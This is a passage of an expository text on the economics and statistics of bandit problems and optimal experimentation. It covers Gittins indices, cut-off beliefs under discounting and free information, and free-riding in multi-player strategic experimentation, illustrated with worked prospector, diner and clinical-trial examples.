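For any prior, patience also limits how much an optimal player gives up by experimenting. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, add up the differences between the payoff of the action that currently looks best and that of the action she actually takes. They do not discount this sum. If she discounts by a factor δ per period, its expected value is at most

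(E[best payoff] − E[worst payoff]) × δ/(1 − δ),

where the best and worst payoffs are those of the best and worst actions for the true state. With a safe and a risky arm, the difference in brackets is E|μ − s|, which is also (f − s) + (f − m).

An optimal player can always take the best-looking action forever, so she gives up payoff today only if her expected future payoff rises enough to compensate her. Since that payoff can never exceed f on average, the total sacrifice must be finite. This holds for any kind of information, including information that does not depend on her actions.

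With very short periods, δ/(1 − δ) periods come to 1/r years. For the prospector at p = 0.2, the bound is therefore (1.2 + 3.2)/0.1 = 44 million, while her expected sacrifice is only about 3.9 million. Her payoff from the best strategy starts at U instead of at the worst payoff, so the same argument gives a tighter bound of (f − U)/r, or 9.3 million. Rosenberg and colleagues show that the original bound cannot be improved for decision problems in general, using an example with many actions in which the total expected sacrifice comes arbitrarily close to it.

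### The cut-off when payoffs arrive smoothly

In the restaurant example the payoffs have Brownian noise, so news can be good or bad at any moment and is never conclusive. Bolton and Harris analysed this case with discounting in 1999. The solution follows from the equation for U, and the cut-off is again a fixed value of I.

Write μ_H and μ_L for the good and the bad quality, and let ρ = (μ_H − μ_L)²/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio. While the player uses the risky arm, her payoff satisfies

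rU = rm + (ρ/2) · p²(1 − p)² · U″.

The last term is GU in the earlier notation, and it is now positive because U curves upwards.

One solution is U = m, for a player who never leaves the risky arm. To this one can add C·h(p), where C is a constant and

h(p) = (1 − p) · Ω(p)^α.

Differentiating twice gives p²(1 − p)²h″ = α(α + 1)h, so the equation holds if

α(α + 1) = 2r/ρ.

This has one positive and one negative root. The negative root would make the payoff infinite as p approaches 1, which leaves

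α = [−1 + √(1 + 8r/ρ)]/2.

Two conditions at the cut-off determine C and p*. Value matching requires that U equal s at p*, so C·h(p*) = s − m(p*). Smooth pasting requires that the slope of U be zero there, so that the curve joins the flat line U = s without a kink. If there were a kink, the player could experiment at p* for a short time Δ, during which noise would move her belief by an amount proportional to √Δ. She would gain from upward moves and lose nothing from downward ones, because she could switch to the safe arm, so her expected gain would also be proportional to √Δ. The expected payoff she gave up by experimenting would be proportional to Δ. For small enough Δ the gain would be larger, so p* could not be the best place to stop.

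The slope of h is −h(p)(p + α)/[p(1 − p)]. With value matching, smooth pasting becomes

p(1 − p)(μ_H − μ_L) = (s − m)(p + α) at p = p*.

The left-hand side equals p(μ_H − m), because μ_H − m = (1 − p)(μ_H − μ_L). Splitting μ_H − m into (μ_H − s) + (s − m) turns it into (f − s) + p(s − m). Subtracting p(s − m) from both sides leaves f − s = α(s − m), or

I(p*) = α.

Solving this for p* gives

p* = α(s − μ_L) / [(α + 1)(μ_H − s) + α(s − μ_L)].

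Cohen and Solan give the same cut-off, and their value of α for purely Brownian payoffs matches the root above. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) gives a formula for payoffs with both Brownian noise and lumps of a fixed size. It also reduces to this one when there is one player and the lumps carry no information. With α = r/λ, μ_H = g and μ_L = 0, the formula also gives the prospector's cut-off.

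### Noise matters again

The way payoffs arrive affects the cut-off for an impatient player, who loses more when learning is slow. It did not affect the cut-off for a patient player with a background signal.

For the diner with σ = 4, ρ is 2.25 a week. To have a hurdle of 0.2 without any reviews, she would need r = 0.27 a week, so next week's dinner would count only about three quarters as much as tonight's. Her cut-off would then be 0.25. If σ doubled to 8, α would rise to 0.6 and the cut-off to 0.43.

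The four payoff processes compared earlier all give the same incentive to experiment, but with r = 0.27 and no reviews they have different hurdles. The equation for lumps, in the version that Hörner and colleagues give, is

(ρ/2)α(α + 1) + (λ_1 − λ_0)α + λ_0(λ_0/λ_1)^α − λ_0 = r,

where λ_1 and λ_0 are the rates at which a good and a bad arm produce lumps, and ρ now refers only to the smooth part of the payoff.

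| How the points arrive | Hurdle α | Cut-off belief |
|---|---|---|
| In lumps of 1 point, 8 or 2 times a week | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Smoothly, with noise σ = 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Smoothly at 2 a week; a good one adds a 6-point lump about once a week | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| In lumps of 10 points, 0.8 or 0.2 times a week | 0.65 | 0.44 |

A myopic diner's cut-off would be 0.67 in every row. When lumps are small and frequent, a diner learns quickly if a restaurant is bad, so it can be worthwhile to try one that is probably bad even if she is very impatient. When lumps are rare and large, she needs a much higher chance that the restaurant is good.

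For a patient player, the hurdle is roughly r divided by the rate at which her log odds fall when the arm is bad. That rate is λ for the prospector and ρ/2 for the diner. If payoffs arrive smoothly with σ = 4, a diner who discounts at 10% a year, or about 0.2% a week, has a hurdle of 0.0017. She would keep trying the new restaurant until she thought it had less than one chance in 290 of being good.

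### Free information on top of impatience

Most players face both impatience and free information. For exponential bandits the two hurdles simply add up. An earlier version of the paper on them, Cripps, Keller and Rady's *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2003), gives the payoff of a player who uses the safe arm while information arrives from elsewhere. If it arrives at k0 times the speed of her own experiments, she expects

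s + [k0/(r/λ + k0)] · (f − s).

She eventually learns the truth at no cost, but the delay takes away part of the gain. Comparing this payoff with that of using the risky arm gives the rule

I > r/λ + k0.

When r is zero, this is the undiscounted rule, and when k0 is zero it is the prospector's.

Suppose a neighbour's drilling also reveals a good site, at the same rate as the prospector's own, so k0 = 1. The prospector's hurdle rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and her cut-off from 0.1 to 0.27. At p = 0.2 she now stays at the old field and waits, and her payoff is 5.0 instead of 4.27.

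Extra information that arrives only while she drills lowers the hurdle instead. Cohen and Solan measure the value of such information by comparing the optimal payoffs with and without it. Suppose that the drill also brings up rock cores, and that cores from a good site prove it is good at rate 0.5 a year. The hurdle falls to 0.1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1 and the cut-off to 0.057. At p = 0.2 her payoff rises from 4.27 to 4.52, so the cores are worth about 0.26 million a year to her. The neighbour's results are worth almost three times as much, because she can use them without leaving the old field.

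With Brownian payoffs the hurdle is still a constant, but not a simple sum. Below the cut-off the player now has a payoff above s, since free information may raise her belief enough to bring her back. Matching the two parts of U at the cut-off, and requiring that a unit of information be worth exactly its cost there, gives

I(p*) = k0(1 + α_0) + (1 + k0)α_1,

where α_0 and α_1 are the positive roots of α(α + 1) = 2r/ρ with ρ multiplied by k0 and by 1 + k0 respectively. These are the speeds at which she learns from the safe arm and from the risky arm.

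For the diner who discounts at 10% a year and reads reviews with k0 = 0.2, the hurdle is 0.203 and the cut-off is 0.253 instead of 0.25, so the undiscounted rule is a very good approximation. The rule would be a poor approximation for the prospector if reports reached her at only 1% of the speed of drilling, because nearly all of her hurdle of 0.21 would come from impatience.

### As the discount rate goes to zero

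With no free information, the hurdle shrinks to zero as r does. Cohen and Solan note that α is zero when r = 0 and infinite when r is infinite, the case that corresponds to the myopic player. The table shows the prospector, starting from p = 0.2, at increasing levels of patience.

| Discount rate | Cut-off belief | Years without a strike before she leaves | Chance of leaving a good site | U | (f − U)/r, in millions |
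|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 44% | 4.27 | 9.3 |
| 1% | 0.013 | 5.9 | 5.2% | 4.96 | 24.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.0013 | 10.5 | 0.5% | 5.16 | 39.7 |

As the discount rate falls, the prospector's payoff approaches f = 5.2 and the chance of a permanent mistake goes to zero. The last column gives her yearly shortfall as a discounted total, which grows by about 15 million with each tenfold cut in the discount rate. It grows because a more patient prospector tolerates a longer dry spell, and each additional year at a barren site costs her 4 million.

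The total therefore grows without limit. But if the prospector gets even weak reports for free, say with k0 = 0.05, her hurdle falls only to 0.05 as r goes to zero. Her cut-off approaches about 0.03, and the total stays finite.

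## Success-or-failure trials and the weight of past observations

Statisticians mostly study bandit problems in separate rounds, without a background signal, and their standard example is a clinical trial. Suppose a doctor treats one patient after another. An old treatment cures a known share s of patients, and a new one, the risky arm, cures an unknown share μ. A cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the quality of the risky arm is its probability of success.

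The belief about a success probability μ is usually a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with density proportional to μ^(a−1)(1 − μ)^(b−1). Each success raises a by one and each failure raises b by one. The mean is m = a/(a + b), and the weight w = a + b is the number of past observations the belief is equivalent to. The variance is m(1 − m)/(w + 1), so for a fixed mean, a larger weight makes the belief more precise.

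Under Beta(1, 1), every cure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Beta(10, 10) has the same mean, one half, but ten times the weight. One cure raises the mean to 2/3 under Beta(1, 1) but only to 11/21, or about 0.524, under Beta(10, 10).

### Two patients

Earlier sections fixed the safe payoff and looked for the cut-off belief. One can also fix the belief and find the safe payoff that makes the player indifferent about which arm to use first. Statisticians call this payoff the break-even value of the risky arm.

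Suppose the doctor has two patients left and starts from Beta(1, 1). If she tries the new treatment on the first patient, she expects half a cure. If it works, she uses it again and expects 2/3 of a cure. If it fails, its mean drops to 1/3 and she gives the second patient the old treatment. Her expected number of cures is

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × s = 5/6 + s/2.

With the old treatment for both patients she expects 2s. The two are equal at s = 5/9, or about 0.556. (She could also use the old treatment first and the new one second, but that teaches her nothing in time and is worse than the old treatment twice when s is above one half.)

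Under Beta(10, 10), 11/21 replaces 2/3 in the same calculation, and the break-even value is 32/63, or about 0.508. Both doctors expect the new treatment to cure half their patients. If the old treatment cures 53%, only the doctor with the Beta(1, 1) belief should try the new one on her first patient.

The calculation works for any belief about μ, beta or not. If the mean is m and the variance v, the mean after a cure is m + v/m, and the break-even value for two patients comes to

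m + v/(1 + m).

Variance is the right measure of uncertainty here, unlike for the full-information payoff. The doctor sees only one result before her last choice. That result can take only two values, and the variance determines how far it moves the mean of her belief. With more patients to come, other features of the belief matter too.

More patients also make learning more valuable, because she can use what she learns more often:

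| Patients left | Break-even value, Beta(1, 1) | Break-even value, Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.508 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.514 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.518 |
| 5 | 0.636 | 0.521 |

### The Gittins index and its learning component

If the number of patients is unlimited and each one counts for a fixed fraction β of the one before, the break-even value is the Gittins index. A β of one half describes a doctor who always thinks there is an even chance of another patient. The index is then about 0.559 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.509 for Beta(10, 10), close to the values for two patients, because such a doctor expects to treat two patients.

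The index matters most when several arms are unknown. In *Celebrating 70* (2012), an interview, the statistician Donald Berry explains that Gittins split a problem with k unknown arms into k separate problems. In each, the task is to find how good a known arm must be to make the player indifferent between it and one of the unknown arms. The best strategy is always to use the arm with the highest index.

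Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, gives an equivalent definition. Each rule for when to stop using the arm has a ratio, which is the expected discounted payoff before stopping divided by the expected discounted number of rounds. The index is the highest ratio that any rule achieves. In the two-patient example, a doctor who uses the new treatment until it fails or she runs out of patients expects 5/6 of a cure over an average of 1.5 patients. The ratio is 5/9, the same index that the first definition gives.

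Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, define the learning component as the index minus the expected immediate reward. It is the most expected immediate reward, s − m, that the player will give up to experiment. They prove for both success-or-failure and normal arms that, if two arms have the same expected immediate reward, the one with the more uncertain reward rate has the larger learning component. In the two-patient version, the learning component falls from 0.056 under Beta(1, 1) to 0.008 under Beta(10, 10).

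A more optimistic belief can have a smaller learning component. With two patients left and a belief of weight 2, the learning component rises from 0.027 at a mean of 0.1 to a maximum of 0.057 at a mean of about 0.41, then falls to 0.016 at a mean of 0.9. The break-even value keeps rising with the mean, because the mean rises faster than the learning component falls.

### How much one trial teaches

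If the old treatment cures exactly half the patients, perfect information is worth 0.125 cures per patient to the doctor with a Beta(1, 1) belief about the new treatment's cure rate. The new treatment is better half the time, by an average of 0.25 in those cases. For a Beta(10, 10) belief, the value is about 0.044.

A single trial of the new treatment raises the expected cures for the next patient by 0.083 under Beta(1, 1) and by 0.012 under Beta(10, 10). These gains are two thirds of the value of perfect information under Beta(1, 1) and only about a quarter of it under Beta(10, 10). A doctor whose belief carries more weight has less to learn, and she also learns a smaller share of it from each patient. As a result, the learning component for two patients falls by a factor of seven between the two beliefs, while the value of perfect information falls by a factor of less than three.

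The learning component can exceed the value of perfect information. With five patients left, the two are 0.136 and 0.125 for Beta(1, 1). This happens because experimenting lowers the expected payoff from the first patient, but the doctor can gain from the result with each of the other four.

The incentive to experiment does not depend on how fast the doctor learns, so it cannot determine her choice alone. At the break-even value for two patients, the incentive is 1.8 for Beta(1, 1) and 5.1 for Beta(10, 10). Each figure is the reciprocal of the share of the gain from full information, f − s, that one trial provides at that safe payoff. The doctor therefore needs a higher hurdle when her belief is heavier, whereas the patient player with a background signal could apply the same hurdle, k0, to every belief, and the discounting player with two possible qualities could also use a constant hurdle.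 At a given safe payoff, a heavier belief with the same mean has a lower incentive, because the lighter belief is a mean-preserving spread of it. The incentive and the break-even value therefore both fall as precision rises.

### Yu's two theorems

Gittins and Wang prove their results for particular distributions, one at a time, under geometric discounting. Yu proves general versions for exponential families, a class that includes success-or-failure trials, normal payoffs, counts of random events and exponentially distributed waiting times. The prior belief must have the matching (conjugate) form, described by a prior mean and a prior weight.

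The player chooses between two arms for n rounds, and the payoff from round i has weight a_i. V is the highest total payoff she can expect. It rises with the prior mean of either arm when the prior weight is fixed, and falls as the prior weight of either arm rises when the prior mean is fixed.

Yu's proofs use backward induction, which starts from the last round and works towards the present. With one round left, V is the larger of the two means times that round's weight. It never falls as a mean rises, it is convex in each mean, and the prior weights do not affect it. The induction shows that if these properties hold with n − 1 rounds left, they also hold with n.

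For the mean, Yu compares beliefs by their likelihood ratio. One belief is higher than another if the ratio of its density to the other's rises with the arm's quality. This order is stronger than first-order stochastic dominance, and Bayes' rule preserves it because an observation multiplies both densities by the same likelihood function. A higher belief makes high payoffs more likely, and after any given payoff the player's belief is higher than if she had started from the lower one. By the induction hypothesis, both changes raise her value in the next round.

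Proving that V is convex in the mean takes one more comparison, between an even mixture of a low and a high belief and the belief halfway between them. Both have the same mean, but payoffs are more spread out under the mixture. Since V is convex with n − 1 rounds left, this spread raises its expected value, so V is also convex with n rounds left.

A light belief is valuable because V is convex. When a light belief and a heavy one have the same mean and n rounds are left, any given observation moves the light belief's mean further, as with Beta(1, 1) compared with Beta(10, 10), and a convex V gains from larger movements on average. The light belief can also predict more scattered payoffs, which helps for the same reason, but in the doctor's case both beliefs predict the same chance of a cure, equal to the mean. After the observation the light belief is still lighter, which by the induction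 hypothesis is an advantage in the remaining rounds.

### Which weights on the rounds are allowed

Both theorems hold for any nonnegative weights a_i, but they concern the value of the whole problem. A doctor with two unproven treatments expects more cures if one of them has a lighter prior, but this does not imply that she should use that one first. Results about which arm to choose require stronger conditions on the weights.

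| Result | Weights for which it holds |
|---|---|
| The value V rises with an arm's mean and falls with its prior weight | Any that are not negative |
| An arm's advantage over the other arm rises with its mean | Any that never increase from one round to the next |
| The break-even value against a safe arm rises with the mean and falls with the prior weight | Regular, with the first weight positive |
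| The player should always choose the arm with the highest index | Geometric, over an unlimited future |

The condition in the second row matters because early rounds can otherwise serve only to gather information. Suppose only the second of two patients counts and the old treatment cures half of patients. If the doctor's belief about the new treatment's cure rate is Beta(1, 1), trying it on the first patient raises the second patient's chance of cure by 0.083. If the belief has the same weight but a mean of 0.9, the trial adds nothing, since the doctor would use the new treatment on the second patient even after a failure.

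A sequence of weights is regular if the share of the remaining weight that falls after the current round never rises from one round to the next. Equal weights over a fixed number of rounds are regular, as are geometric weights. *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) showed that under regular weights, a player who uses the safe arm once should use it from then on, because she learns nothing from it and later rounds never gain a larger share of the remaining weight, so experimenting becomes no more worthwhile.

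If the patients' weights are not regular, the doctor may do better to wait before trying the new treatment. Suppose the first of four patients has weight 10 and the others have weight 1, the old treatment cures 55%, and her belief about the new treatment's cure rate is Beta(1, 1). Trying the new treatment on the first patient lowers her expected payoff from that patient by 0.5 and raises it from the later patients by only 0.19. If she instead gives the first patient the old treatment and the second the new one, her expected payoff is 0.075 higher than if she never tries the new one.

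Under regular weights, Yu also finds a break-even observation. If the player is indifferent between the arms and tries the risky one, she stays with it only if the payoff is high enough. The payoff required is never below the prior mean. A payoff that exactly matches her expectation isn't enough, because she has used up a round and her belief has become more precise. This matches the diner with a normal belief, whose incentive to experiment fell when everything she saw was as expected.

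For success-or-failure arms, Berry (1972), in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, proved that if it was optimal to use an arm and it succeeded, it is optimal to use it again (the stay-on-a-winner rule). Leaving an arm whenever it fails is not always optimal. Suppose an old treatment cures 63% of patients, and a doctor with five patients starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior on the new treatment's cure rate. If the new treatment cures the first three patients and fails on the fourth, she should still use it on the fifth, because its expected cure rate is then 2/3.

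### Normal arms and unknown distributions

Yao proves for normal arms that the index never falls as the prior mean or prior variance rises. Less noise can never lower the index, because a player could add random noise to her payoffs and then follow any strategy designed for a noisier arm. Rescaling the units turns this into a result about the prior variance and implies that the learning component grows at least in proportion to the prior standard deviation.

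Suppose the diner expects 5 points at the new restaurant, with noise σ = 4 and a discount factor of 0.99 from one dinner to the next. By Yao's approximation, her index is about 6.8 if the standard deviation of her belief is 2 and about 5.4 if it is 1. If the familiar restaurant is worth 6, she should try the new one only in the first case. If the noise doubled to 8, the index in that case would drop to about 5.8, and she should choose the familiar restaurant.

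A player may not even know what kind of distribution the payoffs follow. *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (Yu, 2011), a companion paper, treats this case with a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over distributions. The player starts with a guess F at the payoff distribution and gives it weight M. After k payoffs, her forecast for the next one is a weighted average of F, with weight M, and the k payoffs she has seen, with weight 1 each. If F puts all its probability on 0 and 1, the Dirichlet process reduces to the beta belief.

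The value of the problem falls as M rises, and it rises as F becomes higher or more spread out. With M = 2, the break-even value for two rounds is 0.556 if F is an even chance of 0 or 1, as found above, and 0.528 if F is an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75. Spread helps here because, under a Dirichlet belief, a wider F at the same M also makes the arm's average payoff more uncertain. When noise lowered the index for a normal arm, Yao had held that uncertainty fixed and changed only the noise.

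The Dirichlet results settle two conjectures that Murray Clayton and Donald Berry made in 1985. The first is that the break-even value falls as M rises. The second is that the break-even observation is at least as high as the break-even value, so a player who was initially indifferent between the arms leaves the risky one if its first payoff is no better than the safe payoff. Yu could not prove the second for exponential families.

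### Other beliefs about the same arm

The beta distribution is convenient, but a doctor's belief may take another form. Yu extends the theorem on weight to any two beliefs about a cure rate that have equal means, provided that the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is concave, so that the more precise belief is relatively more concentrated throughout. For normal payoffs, the extension requires at least one of the two beliefs to be normal.

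These conditions are stricter than a mean-preserving spread. Herschkorn (1997), in *Bandit bounds from stochastic variability extrema*, suggested that a mean-preserving spread might be enough to raise an arm's break-even value, and Yu lists this as an open problem for success-or-failure arms. It is true with two patients because a spread raises the variance. With more patients, the best strategy may keep using an arm after some failures, and its payoff depends on quantities such as the chance of three cures followed by a failure, μ³(1 − μ). This function is not convex in μ, so spreading out the belief can lower its expected value.

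### Two unknown arms

Yu closes by asking whether, when two arms have the same expected payoff but different prior weights, it is always best to start with the one the player knows less about. This is true under geometric discounting over an unlimited future, because the arm with the smaller prior weight has the higher index. Berry conjectured in 1972 that the same holds for success-or-failure arms and a fixed number of equally important rounds, and Yao makes a similar conjecture for normal arms.

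Choosing the arm with the highest Gittins index is not always optimal outside geometric discounting. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example with two rounds and two normal arms. One arm has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other has a variance of 1/2. The index rule starts with the more certain arm once its prior mean exceeds about 0.082, but the best strategy does so only above about 0.116. Between these values, the index rule explores too little. Each index is calculated as if the alternative were a known payoff equal to the index. Here the real alternative is worse than that, which makes learning more valuable. In the paper's simulations with two arms and few rounds, the two strategies behave almost identically, so the loss is small in practice.

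Joshi (1975), in *A Conjecture of Berry Regarding A Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit*, announced a proof of Berry's conjecture. According to *On the Conjecture of Berry Regarding a Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit* (2023), Joshi later acknowledged that the proof was wrong. The 2023 paper shows that it is enough to prove the conjecture for arms with equal means, since raising the lighter arm's mean can only strengthen the case for choosing that arm. It then proves two special cases.

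When both arms have the same two possible qualities, the best strategy is to use the arm with the higher mean. Two beliefs with the same mean are then identical, so arms with equal means are equally well known. By contrast, a myopic player can do very badly when one arm is safe.

The other special case concerns beta beliefs, and the proof covers only a limited number of remaining rounds: the ratio of successes to failures in the lighter belief, a/b, rounded down, plus one. If two treatments both have a mean of 0.9, the doctor should start with the less tested one whenever she has at most ten patients left. If both means are one half, as with Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10), the proof covers at most two patients.

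## Several players who learn from one another

A doctor deciding about a new treatment can learn from other doctors' results, and a diner can ask her friends. Keller and Rady's full model has N players, each with a safe arm and a risky arm of her own. All the risky arms have the same unknown quality, but each player's luck is independent. Everyone sees what everyone else chooses and earns, so they always share the same belief about that quality. The players do not compete, and one player's choices affect another only through the information they reveal.

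### Friends as free reviews

Let J be the total share of time that the other players give to their risky arms, and k the share that one player gives to hers. Information reaches her at the rate k0 + J + k, but she pays only for k. If V is again her expected total shortfall, her equation is

0 = min over k of { f − s + k(s − m) + (k0 + J + k)·GV }.

J appears only next to k0, so to a diner her friends' visits are just like extra restaurant guides. Dividing by the rate of information removes V, as it did for one player, and leaves the old rule with a higher hurdle. She should use the risky arm when

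I > k0 + J.

In the restaurant example, the new restaurant is worth 2 or 8, the familiar one is worth 6, and k0 = 0.2. At p = 0.5 the incentive to experiment is 1, so a diner on her own visits the new restaurant. If a friend already goes there every week, the diner's hurdle rises to 1.2, and she does better to stay at the familiar restaurant and wait for the friend's reports, which economists call free-riding.

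Keller and Rady look for an equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy, which depends only on the current belief, and no player can gain by deviating from it. If every player uses the share k, then J = (N − 1)k, and there are three cases.

- If I ≤ k0, nobody experiments, because reviews alone are the cheaper source of information.
- If I ≥ k0 + N − 1, everyone uses the risky arm all the time, because it is worth doing even when all the others do the same.
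- In between, neither pattern can last. If all the friends went every week, each would prefer to stay away, and if none went, each would prefer to go. The share must therefore leave each of them indifferent, which requires k0 + (N − 1)k = I, or

k = (I − k0)/(N − 1).

This is the only symmetric equilibrium in strategies that change gradually with the belief. For four friends at p = 0.5, the share is 0.8/3, or about 0.27, so each tries the new restaurant roughly one week in four.

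| Number of players | Total experimentation at p = 0.5 | Belief above which all use the risky arm full-time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Here ten friends together make fewer visits than one diner would make alone. In the middle range, each player must receive information from the others at the rate I − k0, which is 0.8 in this case, whatever the size of the group. The group's total is 0.8 plus one player's own share, so it falls as the group grows and each share shrinks. Larger groups experiment more only when the players are optimistic. At p = 0.62, two friends make 2 visits a week, four make 4 and ten make 4.7.

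A single player's choice depends only on whether I is above or below the hurdle, but in a group the size of I also determines how much each player experiments. Four friends each give the new restaurant a share of 0.1 at p = 0.4, 0.27 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.6. The share never falls when I rises, so, as before, neither greater optimism nor a mean-preserving spread ever reduces experimentation. With a normal belief that has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, I is 0.396 and each of the four friends gives the new restaurant a share of about 0.07. If the standard deviation is 1, none of them goes there.

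Friends could also divide the work unequally. At p = 0.5, one could go every week while the others stay away. Her hurdle is then 0.2 and theirs is 1.2, so nobody wants to change. Bolton and Harris found all such equilibria for a good-or-bad arm with smoothly arriving payoffs. With more general payoffs, Keller and Rady require strategies without sudden jumps, which rules out these unequal equilibria.

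### What the friends would agree to

Suppose instead that the friends choose together and want to minimise their average shortfall. If their shares add up to K, the average friend gives up K/N times s − m, while all of them learn at the rate k0 + K. The same division leaves them to minimise

[f − s + (K/N)(s − m)]/(k0 + K),

which equals

(s − m)/N + [(f − s) − k0(s − m)/N]/(k0 + K).

As for one player, the sign of the numerator decides, so either all of them should use the risky arm full-time or none should use it at all. They should use it when

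I > k0/N.

When N friends share what they learn from one dinner and decide cooperatively, each in effect gives up only an Nth of the payoff lost by trying it. For four friends the hurdle is 0.05, which puts the cut-off at p = 0.087. In the symmetric equilibrium, where each friend maximises their own payoff, the cut-off stays at 0.25, the same as for one person alone.

At p = 0.1, each of the four expects only 2.6 points at the new restaurant, 3.4 fewer than at the old one. All four should still go, because the average friend loses 3.6/4.2, or about 0.86 points, per unit of information when everyone visits, compared with 0.2/0.2 = 1 point when everyone waits for reviews. If each friend decides alone, none of them goes, because each would bear the whole 3.4-point loss from their own visit.

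The formula for the total shortfall shows how much free-riding reduces the players' payoffs over the whole future. Starting from p = 0.5 with σ = 4, each player's expected total, in points, is as follows.

| Number of players | Symmetric equilibrium | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.9 |

If the players cooperate, the loss approaches zero as the group grows, but in equilibrium it never falls below about 3.1, however many friends the diner has. At beliefs where the players split their time between the arms, the shortfall per unit of information is exactly s − m for every N. Extra friends help only at beliefs optimistic enough that everyone goes every week.

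Players also free-ride on the reviews. If k0 falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the share of each of the four friends at p = 0.5 rises from 0.27 to 0.32, and they keep experimenting down to p = 0.09. As k0 approaches zero, the share approaches I/(N − 1), but this is not an equilibrium at k0 = 0. Keller and Rady explain why with an arm that never pays if it is bad. As the belief falls, the players' shares shrink so fast that their beliefs approach the truth too slowly for the total shortfall to be finite.

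### The encouragement effect

Friends might also give a player a reason to experiment more. If her dinner goes well, the others become more optimistic and return to the new restaurant, and she learns from their visits. In this encouragement effect, which Bolton and Harris described and named in 1999, a player experiments more now so that the information from others' future experiments arrives sooner.

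This effect is absent without discounting. Keller and Rady point out in the 2015 version of their paper that the beliefs at which nobody experiments are the same for N players as for one. A player who does not discount has no reason to get the others to produce information sooner. In the equation, the value of their future experiments is part of V, which does not affect her choice.

With discounting, V stays in. Let U be a player's payoff from her best strategy. Keller and colleagues show that she should use the risky arm when

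U > s + J(s − m).

U includes everything she expects to learn from the others later, so better prospects can change what she does today. The last term is the incentive to free-ride, which grows with J.

The two forces can be compared for diners who have no reviews and discount at r = 0.27 a week. A diner alone stops trying the new restaurant at p = 0.25. For four diners, the symmetric equilibrium, solved numerically, has a cut-off of about 0.22, so encouragement keeps them going a little longer. If they cooperated, they would continue until 0.097. In equilibrium they also split their time between the two restaurants at every belief from 0.22 to 0.62, where cooperating diners would all go to the new one. In an example from Hörner and colleagues with five players and payoffs that come partly in lumps, the cut-off is 0.45 for a lone player, 0.40 in the symmetric equilibrium and 0.27 under cooperation.

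### When one success settles the question

There is again no encouragement effect for the prospector, whose new site either never pays or eventually produces a strike, even though she discounts. Suppose four prospectors with one crew each can drill at the same site. With the earlier numbers, a lone prospector stops at p = 0.1, and so do all four in the symmetric equilibrium. If they cooperated, they would apply the hurdle r/(λN) and stop at p = 0.031.

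At p = 0.2, each of the four prospectors spends less than 5% of her time on the new site. Her payoff is $4.28 million a year, compared with $4.27 million if she were alone and $4.75 million if they cooperated. If they strike nothing, they do about 1.6 crew-years of drilling in total before giving up, the same as one prospector would do alone. If they cooperated, they would do about 4.1.

Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, give two conditions for encouragement. A player's experiments must make the others more likely to return to the risky arm, and their return must be useful to her. If only good sites produce oil, a prospector can bring the others back only by striking it, but she then knows that the site is good and has nothing left to learn from them. When bad sites also produce an occasional strike, one success doesn't prove that the site is good,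 so she can still learn from the others' drilling. In that case, every equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the belief has at least one player who keeps experimenting past the cut-off at which a lone player would stop.

Prospectors do better by taking turns. In the equilibria that Keller and colleagues construct, one drills while another waits, and they swap roles as the belief falls. If they swap only a finite number of times, the last one to drill stops at 0.1 because nobody will drill in return if she continues. If they take infinitely many, ever shorter turns, the group can get close to the cooperative amount of drilling, although more slowly than it should.

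### Strategies that remember what people did

In all these equilibria, players react only to the current belief, so shirking hurts a player only through the information she fails to produce. Hörner and colleagues let players react to one another's past behaviour as well. They assume two possible qualities, discounting, and choices that players can revise only at short, regular intervals. If payoffs have an informative Brownian component, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to full cooperation as the intervals shrink.

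In these equilibria, all players use the risky arm as long as the belief is above the cooperative cut-off, because if anyone switches to the safe arm early, the others stop experimenting too. This threat is credible just above the cut-off because the belief there is well below the point where a lone player would give up, so playing safe is everyone's best reply to everyone else playing safe. A player deciding whether to defect therefore weighs the payoff she gives up by experimenting against the value of the information from all N players, as a cooperating group would.

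Brownian noise makes the threat strong enough for the same reason that it rules out a kink in a lone player's payoff at her cut-off. Over a short enough interval, the chance that noise raises the belief to a level where joint experimentation is worthwhile has more value than the payoff a defector saves.

The threat of punishment is weaker when news arrives only in lumps. A success can raise the belief so far that even a lone player would want the risky arm, and the others can then no longer punish a defector by stopping. Full cooperation is possible only if one success at the cooperative cut-off leaves the belief at or below the lone player's cut-off. At the restaurant that pays in lumps of 1 point, each lump quadruples the odds that the restaurant is good. With r = 0.27 and no reviews, five friends can sustain full cooperation but four cannot, because five would stop at a lower belief, and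 one lump would not raise that belief above the lone diner's cut-off. If a single success proves that the arm is good, no equilibrium sustains experimentation below the lone player's cut-off as the intervals shrink.

Even when full cooperation is possible, it is only the best equilibrium outcome. In the worst equilibrium, players earn no more than they would alone, and average payoffs anywhere in between are possible. Hörner and colleagues caution that other ways of dividing time into intervals might lead to different results, and their model excludes lumps that are bad news.

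### When players see choices but not results

A company can often see that a rival is still drilling without knowing what the rival has found. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) analyses this case for two players who take turns and discount the future. A bad risky arm never yields a payoff, and a success is visible only to the player who has it.

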